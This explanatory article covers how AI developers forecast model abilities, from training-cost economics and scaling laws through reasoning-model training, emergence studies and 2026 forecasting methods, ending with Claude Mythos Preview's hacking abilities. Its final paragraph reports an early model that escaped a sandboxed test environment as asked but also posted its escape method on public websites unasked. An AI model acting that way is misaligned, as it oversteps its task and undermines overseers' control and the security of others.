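The experiments save money because mistakes are cheaper at small scale. If a final run costs $80 million, a test with a thousandth of its compute costs about $80,000. For a tenth of the price of the final run, a developer can test a hundred changes to the method, drop those that don't help, and use scaling laws to estimate which of the others will help at full size. Those estimates are sometimes wrong, because a change that improves small models may do nothing for large ones. Developers therefore also pay for larger test runs, often called derisking runs, before the final run.

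DeepSeek had already tested two of V3's main design features in its previous model, V2. V3's final run then went smoothly, and the team never had to restart from an earlier saved copy of the model. The $5.6 million figure is low partly because DeepSeek had paid for that earlier testing separately.

As data centres grow, developers can run larger experiments. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. In 2022, one run of that size took OpenAI about three months.

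### Why followers may pay less

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that learns this from others can save much of it. Ideas spread through papers and rumours. Competitors can study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it, or train their own model on its answers (distillation). Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a company can then focus its experiments on it instead of spreading them over many ideas.

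Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leading companies do. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The evidence is weak either way because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide. Much of MiniMax's higher share also comes from a single video model whose cost is uncertain.

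### How long a run can usefully last

A developer can get more compute out of the same chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a developer that starts a very long run is committed to methods and chips that will be out of date before the run ends.

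Suppose a company wants a model by a certain date and has to decide how many years, d, to spend training it. An earlier start gives the chips more time. It also means using older technology, and Epoch AI estimates that training methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much for the same money. The two together make a factor of about 4.05. If the company can't change its methods or chips during the run, the useful training it gets by the deadline is proportional to

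d × 4.05^(−d)

This is largest when d = 1/ln(4.05), about 0.72 years or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit is soft, since by this formula a run of six months or a year achieves about 94% as much as a run of the best length, and a run of 18 months achieves about 70%.

If the trend since 2020 continues, training times will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want more compute will need more chips, either in larger data centres or in several that work on the same run. Doubling the number of chips has the same effect in the cost formula as doubling the length of a run, because both double the chip-hours. But a company that owns its hardware has to buy the extra chips before the run starts, which would have cost another $800 million for a model like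 GPT-4.

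## 2024 and 2025: Reasoning models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The company trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. This training favours whatever reasoning leads to right answers. Within a year, reasoning models had made pretraining compute a poor guide to which model was best.

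### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. The scores are for a single attempt at each question. AIME is a contest for America's best high-school mathematicians, and GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions hard enough to test people with doctorates.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 74% |
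| MATH | 60% | 95% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 60% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40% | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 62% | 69% |
| MMLU | 88% | 91% |

The gains were largest in mathematics, physics and programming, and small in biology. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that o1 scored only modestly on them.

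During training, o1's AIME score rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, even though users saw a jump between two products. The score also rose with the time o1 spent on each question. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it further, to 83%.

Since GPT-4o and o3, the successor to o1, had similar pretraining loss, a scaling law for pretraining would have predicted little difference between them.

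### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's own experiment, R1-Zero, in detail. The team started from the pretrained version of V3 and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to reason before answering. It then rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning in the required format, but not for the content of that reasoning.

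For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the algorithm, GRPO, gave each attempt a weight:

weight = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. A single right attempt among 16 would get a weight of 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing to the model's training.

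R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. In one solution, an intermediate version stopped to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then rechecked its steps.

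Guo and colleagues say they did not explicitly teach the model how to reason. They hoped it would reason better, but they did not target the particular strategies it developed. OpenAI's researchers had a similar experience with o1, according to Sequoia Capital, which interviewed them. The model's backtracking and self-correction led it to approach problems in ways that sometimes surprised the researchers.

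R1-Zero's score and the length of its answers both jumped at step 8,200 because the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The rise in score was one of the steepest, and anyone who saw only the curve might have mistaken it for a sudden new ability.

### Where the self-correction came from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to the pretrained V3 model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. V3 already wrote phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its answers with such phrases were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

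Liu and colleagues also suspected that answers were growing longer partly because of a flaw in GRPO. In the version they studied, the algorithm divides an answer's weight by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens, which encourages longer wrong answers. Without this division, wrong answers stopped getting longer.

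Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many public models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from pretrained models that hardly ever used it. Accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. In OLMo-3, whose developers released copies from every stage of training, "wait" was rare after the main part of pretraining and became common only in a later part, when the developers added examples of step-by-step reasoning to the text. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

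The "aha moment" is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces new ways of thinking. But accuracy rose whether or not the word appeared, and that rise still needs an explanation.

### New ability or better reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. They used a measure called pass@k, which gives the model k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them is right. If the chance of success on one attempt is p and the attempts are independent, then

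pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what it can do at all.

In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, on olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its results on those problems changed as follows:

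| Reinforcement learning steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but the share it could solve at all fell slightly. The pattern was similar in other model families and in programming. Given enough attempts at AIME 2024, the original Qwen model could solve 23 of the 30 problems, while a version trained by reinforcement learning could solve 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning trained on R1's answers, could solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

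A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one that was valid. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger scale, counting a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning beat the original on AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was clearest on the 2025 contest, which took place after the developers had collected the original model's training text. But the advantage was less apparent on easier mathematics tests and absent on a test with many physics problems. The result also depends on another language model's judgement of the reasoning, because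 there were too many solutions for people to check by hand.

Pass@k has a further weakness when a problem has many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts, and will probably fail 128 times in a row. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the success rate rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model can now solve a problem that had looked impossible, although training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. The same arithmetic can turn a smooth improvement into a jump in exact-match scores.

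To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented unfamiliar kinds of algebra and trained models only on single operations. The models got better at chains of two to five operations, and their success depended closely on how accurately they performed each step. In other experiments, practising the parts was often not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored close to zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems.

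Such examples seem to matter because of how GRPO weights attempts. If every attempt fails, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore picked problems that a model could solve barely or not at all, fine-tuned it on a few solutions from a stronger model, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

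On balance, the short public experiments support Yue and colleagues. Most of the improvement was in reliability, and new strategies tended to come from examples. This pattern may not hold for the leading companies' much longer runs. The 450-step run in the table used less than a tenth as many attempts as R1-Zero's training, on a far smaller model. Wen and colleagues cite a team that found gains at up to 1,024 attempts.

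### When to call an ability new

Researchers call it elicitation when they get a model to show an ability it already has. If reinforcement learning is largely elicitation, whether a jump counts as new depends on how many attempts the older model was allowed and whether its answers could be checked. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a certain kind of programming task from 1% to 70%. A company with automatic tests could already have got a working program by running the old model a few hundred times. A customer who asks once and can't check the answer could not have relied on the old model, but now gets a working program 70% of the time.

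Jumps in reliability should be easier to foresee than new abilities, because a developer can give a pretrained model hundreds of attempts at a task and see whether it ever succeeds. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 similarly relied on problems that small models solved occasionally. A quick safety test, however, can miss a dangerous ability that is still unreliable. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, yet further training might make it succeed regularly.

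### GPT-4.5

Meanwhile, OpenAI was still testing what larger pretraining could do. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. According to *GPT 4.5*, no single cluster available to the company had enough chips, so its engineers spread the run over several. The model was also expensive to use, at $150 per million output tokens, ten times the price of GPT-4o.

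Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic, which would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. Press reports had already suggested that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile.

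However, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as its size implied. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's gain was on that trend or slightly above it. The comparison is rough because it applies one company's trend to another's models, but it suggests that pretraining still worked, although developers had found cheaper ways to get better results.

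### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Scaling up training compute another hundredfold, as with earlier whole-number versions of GPT, would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. By You's estimate, such a run would have needed at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them for experiments and for serving users.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. Before then, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model trained with the new methods, using $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training,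 matches one trained with the old methods for $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts, which cost more with a larger model. It also needs a large supply of good problems. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

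Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks its total development compute was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 was a strong model, but the testers Wildeford followed mostly considered it an incremental improvement (*GPT-5*). *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes an earlier expectation of a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Part of the letdown was probably because OpenAI had already released o1 and o3, which had shown users much of what reasoning could do.

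Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further growth would then be expensive. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 in 2026, it credited a large bet on pretraining, among other things.

### What pretraining compute failed to predict

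GPT-5 was far smaller than forecasters would have expected from the trend in pretraining compute, and someone who knew its actual size would have wrongly ranked it below GPT-4.5. Forecasters could have used pretraining compute to predict roughly how much GPT-4.5 would improve on GPT-4, but not that smaller reasoning models would overtake GPT-4.5.

Even a compute total that included post-training would have given little sign of an important change. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Epoch AI estimates that the effect on performance was like that of ten times as much pretraining, which would have counted as half a version in OpenAI's old numbering.

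The forecaster also could not have fixed the error by adding the same amount to every score. The AIME forecast would have needed an enormous correction, while the forecasts for biology questions and some kinds of writing would have been nearly right.

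## 2025 and 2026: Tests of the prediction methods and the role of chance

The forecasting methods of 2024 worked on a few benchmarks that their inventors had chosen. In 2025 other researchers asked how often such forecasts work on tasks in general. Some found that forecasting is hard partly because of chance, since two models of the same size, trained by the same method on the same text, can end up with different abilities.

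### How often tasks follow a trend

The broadest check came from Lourie and colleagues, who found predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. They took their data from an earlier study that had trained models of various sizes on several collections of text. A task counted as predictable if its scores stayed close to this curve as the models' loss, x, fell:

score = a × e^(cx) + b

The constants a, b and c come from the fit. On some of the other 28 tasks, models with lower loss did worse. On others, scores changed direction partway, varied too widely to extrapolate, or showed no trend. The rest were breakthrough tasks, on which scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

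The curve also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. Both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but when it was measured on computer code, the C4 models looked much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On another test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection seemed better. Loss on code presumably depends partly on how much code a model was trained on, which has little to do with choosing sensible endings.

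Small differences in testing also affected the results. As loss improved, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The first study's version of the test offered fewer answer options, among other differences. The second study showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because its models' losses were too similar. A trend did appear in the first study, which covered a wider range of losses.

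### Forecasts that worked under controlled conditions

Five months later, a team at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report on 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 popular benchmarks. They kept the training method and the mixture of text the same, and in the main experiment they used 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula skips loss and goes straight from training compute, C, to accuracy, Q:

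−log(Q) = A/C^α

OpenAI had used the same form for GPT-4's programming score. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

If Q is 5% at some level of compute and α is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log(Q) by 0.63, so Q rises to 15%, 30%, 47% and then 62%. The gains grow and then shrink, so one formula can describe both the steep part of a curve and the flatter parts around it.

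The team fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors averaged 2 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K maths problems. The team also tried two-step forecasts like Meta's for Llama 3, but these had errors about three times as large because a mistake in the first step carries over into the second.

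The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple chose popular benchmarks, while many of the other study's 46 tasks came from the deliberately hard BIG-bench. The Apple team also fitted its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which leaves out the flat part of the curve on a breakthrough task. The team says that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and only for a fixed mixture of training text. When it trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on maths and code stayed near chance. A fixed mixture is not enough, however, since Lourie and colleagues found that most tasks were irregular even when the text stayed the same.

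Both results can therefore be true. Once models have begun to do a task, a developer that changes only the scale can often forecast the score of a model several times larger. These forecasts don't cover an ability that no model has yet, or a typical new generation, in which the developer changes the training text, the method and the post-training at once.

### Models that differ only by chance

A random seed is a number that fixes a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training text, so repeating a run with another seed gives an independent result. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a chart of the models' scores can't show how much of the variation is due to luck.

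Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured the role of chance by training small models hundreds of times. In one experiment, they taught models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common score jumped when the successful group became the larger one.

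An invented example shows how a smooth change in the odds produces a jump. Suppose a model that learns a task scores 90% and one that doesn't scores 5%. Two developers each train one model of every size:

| Relative model size | Chance of learning the task | Average score over many runs | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
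| 4 | 30% | 31% | 90% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 5% |
| 16 | 85% | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| 32 | 97% | 87% | 90% | 90% |

Both developers see a sudden jump, but at model sizes that differ by a factor of four. About 62% of developers in this position would see their three smallest models fail and so have no trend to extrapolate, even though the chance of success has already reached 30%.

Training more models with different random seeds would reveal the trend. A developer that trained ten models of relative size 2 would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, each doubling in size takes four times the compute, so the ten runs together would take about 4% of the compute for the largest model.

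Zhao and colleagues found such differences in practice on a counting task, where the scores for one seed jumped as the models grew, while those for another rose in nearly a straight line. The addition task also had a real threshold. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers (successive stages of processing), but well before most runs succeeded.

Training large models this many times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of public models. They randomized some of the parameters near the model's output and trained the model further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, some of the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. All 80 copies of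 a version three times as large scored around 25% or better. This is evidence that chance affects whether a model learns a format, and weaker evidence that chance affects knowledge or reasoning.

The team also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The test sentences distinguished the correct rule of English grammar from a simpler rule that also fitted the question examples in the training text. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the simpler rule.

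Exact scoring can't explain these splits, because the models still fell into separate groups when the researchers measured the loss on the right answers. Loss on ordinary training text, however, formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, so a forecast of that loss could be accurate for every model without showing which ones had learned the task.

### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, published in June 2026 by a team at New York University, traces some of this luck to a part of the model called attention. As a language model processes a token, it takes in information from earlier tokens through components called attention heads. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, called its attention pattern, and passes on information from them in those proportions.

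Continuing a repeated list, for example, takes at least two patterns. One attention head has to pick out the token just before the current one. Another can then use that information to find the matching place in the first copy of the list and retrieve the token that came next.

The team tested this on Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The team used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The prompt was a sequence of numbers followed by the same sequence without its last number. Every model of the two largest sizes learned to supply the missing number, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and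 the next. Meanwhile, some attention heads changed from weighting all tokens about equally to picking out particular ones.

To test whether the new attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers took the last copy that failed and made 16 of its heads use the next copy's patterns, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the later performance, so the model had already learned most of what it needed apart from those patterns.

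Such patterns may be slow to appear because a head that is slightly closer to the right pattern performs little better. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 500 tokens gives the one useful token only 0.2%. The team's experiments with invented tasks fit this explanation. In one, each cell in a row changed according to the cells next to it, and a model had to predict the next row. With rows of 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, it learned immediately. Models with more heads also did better, possibly because each head searches for a pattern separately. That could be one reason larger models learn tasks more reliably.

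These experiments help explain when an ability appears but don't predict it, because the researchers could only identify which patterns to insert by using a copy that already had the ability. The experiments also covered only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. It is not yet known whether more complex abilities arise in the same way.

### Three forecasting methods from 2026

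Models trained with the same compute vary so much that one option is to forecast the best results instead of typical ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses the scores of thousands of post-trained public models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, a score that 98% of models should fall below. The researchers fitted this limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, which was usually three months long. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of 98%. Across all six, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a limit that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately.

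The limit for mathematics kept rising. In a related calculation, the best score that models with 13 billion parameters could reach on hard MATH problems rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Most of the progress in mathematics came from better training, so a forecast based on compute would have missed it. The researchers checked the limits only at amounts of compute that earlier models had used, so the results don't show whether the method works for larger models.

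Another approach is to test how well a model predicts the steps of a solution that it could not have produced. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models an expert's solution and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to each token. From these they calculated 80 measures, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. The measures can show progress before the model solves a single problem by itself.

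Patel and colleagues used combinations of these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on benchmarks they had not used to choose the combinations. The agreement with the true ranking averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave only 0.36. The method also helped choose training text. The researchers compared 25 collections of text using tiny models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a one-billion-parameter model. They ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly, judging by later results from the larger models.

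To test forecasts over time, the researchers used saved copies from the training of OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They used the first 80,000 steps to predict its scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. The new method's typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. Its advantage varied by benchmark, and on one science test it was off by 4.9 points while the forecast from loss was off by 0.1. These forecasts all rely on early results from the same run, so they could help a developer decide whether to continue training but not whether to start.

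Hints allow a forecast to start from models that can't do the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution and measured how their accuracy changed as they revealed more of it. They also tried letting the model choose each token jointly with a stronger "teacher" model that could see the solution. Leaving out the limits on the lowest and highest scores, their formula is:

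accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the other constants come from the fit. In this formula, help and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as raising C by 2, or using a hundred times the compute. Researchers can therefore use the scores of small models with help to forecast how larger models will do without it, by setting H to zero.

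The main test used Delphi, a series of public models trained by one method with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP score close to zero on GSM8K. With the teacher's help, their results predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, while the usual method's prediction was 13 points too low. The researchers also tested four families of post-trained models, using hints from the solution. The usual method, applied to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on AIME problems, but it scored 12%. The prediction with hints was off by 3 points. Hints reduced the median error over all the families and benchmarks from 21 points to 4.3.

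Chance also affected forecasts from the Delphi series, which originally had only one seed at most levels of compute. Those forecasts were off by an average of 10.2 points. The researchers trained more seeds and averaged the results, which cut the error to 3.3 points. The method also needs correct solutions, which are scarce for problems that no person or model has solved. The main comparison left out cases in which every model scored zero, so it gives little idea of how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears.

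### Algorithms that help only large models

Developers also use small experiments to choose training methods, which is harder when a method's benefit depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

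This happens when the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.04 with an old method and −0.05 with a new one, and the two methods are equally good at compute C₀. To match what the new method achieves with compute C, the old one needs C₀ × (C/C₀)^1.25. The new method is therefore more efficient by a factor of

(C/C₀)^0.25

At 10,000 times C₀, the new method is ten times as efficient as the old one. But a developer that tests it at C₀ will see no benefit, and one that tests it at a hundredth of C₀ will find it needs about three times as much compute.

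*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the most important past improvements were scale-dependent. One was the replacement of LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, the attention-based design of today's language models. The other was Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and training text. Together they account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the study could explain at 2023 training scale, measured logarithmically. Its conference version puts the total gain at 6,930-fold. Because gains multiply, that implies a factor of more than 2,000 from scale-dependent changes and only about two or three from everything else. These figures depend on extrapolating from smaller experiments.

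Sources disagree about how well small tests predict a method's benefit at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that some improvements do harm at small scale. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that transformers were much better than earlier networks even at very small scale, but agrees that small tests are less predictive when benefits vary with scale. A small test may therefore show that a method is promising and still badly underestimate how much it will help at large scale.

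The same effect complicates forecasts that assume training methods will keep improving at a steady rate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single old improvement can look like several new ones, because its benefit keeps growing as developers use more compute. If compute stopped growing, measured progress would slow. Davidson expects the distortion to be small when a company compares each year's methods with the previous year's, since compute grows much less over one year than over ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions can alter estimates of this progress by almost a factor of ten.

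Small tests can also fail because researchers choose poor settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not see a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. At those rates, 16 tries with the smaller model are about as likely to find a good combination as 4 tries with the larger one. They still advise against relying on small models for exact forecasts, because small errors grow when extrapolated. They think such experiments are better for learning how a design behaves as models grow.

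### How far small models are a guide to the largest

Training the largest Delphi model took 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the estimate for GPT-4 and 1/2,000 of what GPT-4.5 probably took. The Apple team's largest model took less than half as much as Delphi's. A leading company can train its own series of models at much larger scales. If the hint method could still forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute at those scales, runs of 10²³ FLOP could support a forecast for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these studies tested that, and success between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP doesn't guarantee it.

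Forecasts of loss have the best record over such distances. Small models can also help a developer choose between training texts or designs, provided the developer tests several sizes and tunes the settings carefully. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, and the best forecasts so far are for benchmarks with known answers and models trained by one method. The 2026 studies offer little evidence about agents or about what a long run of reinforcement learning will add.

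Luck should matter less for abilities that small models sometimes learn, since larger models learn them more reliably. It may still matter for abilities at the limit of what the largest model can learn. A developer that can afford only one final training run can't tell whether a missing ability was impossible to learn at that scale or would have appeared with another seed.

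## 2026: Security, protein-design and robot-control abilities in general-purpose models

Researchers had tested most of their forecasting methods on benchmarks with known answers, but several abilities that surprised people in 2026 appeared when general-purpose models worked as agents, writing code and using tools. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at attacking software to put on general sale. In the autumn, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design proteins, and people found that the models could also control robots.

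### Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an outsider could misuse, and an exploit is a working way to misuse it, for example to take control of the program. A model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but unable to exploit them, which is roughly how Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, in March 2026.

A month later the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and partly succeeded 29 more times.

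The team also ran both models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst failure a model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program.

| Severity of the failure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | a handful |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor failures as Opus 4.6, but only Mythos Preview ever took full control.

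The model also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Some Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

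Anthropic gave access only to about 50 companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair it first. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes one of the incidents that worried the company. Researchers had asked an early version of the model to break out of a sealed-off test environment and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher. The model got out and emailed him, but it also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

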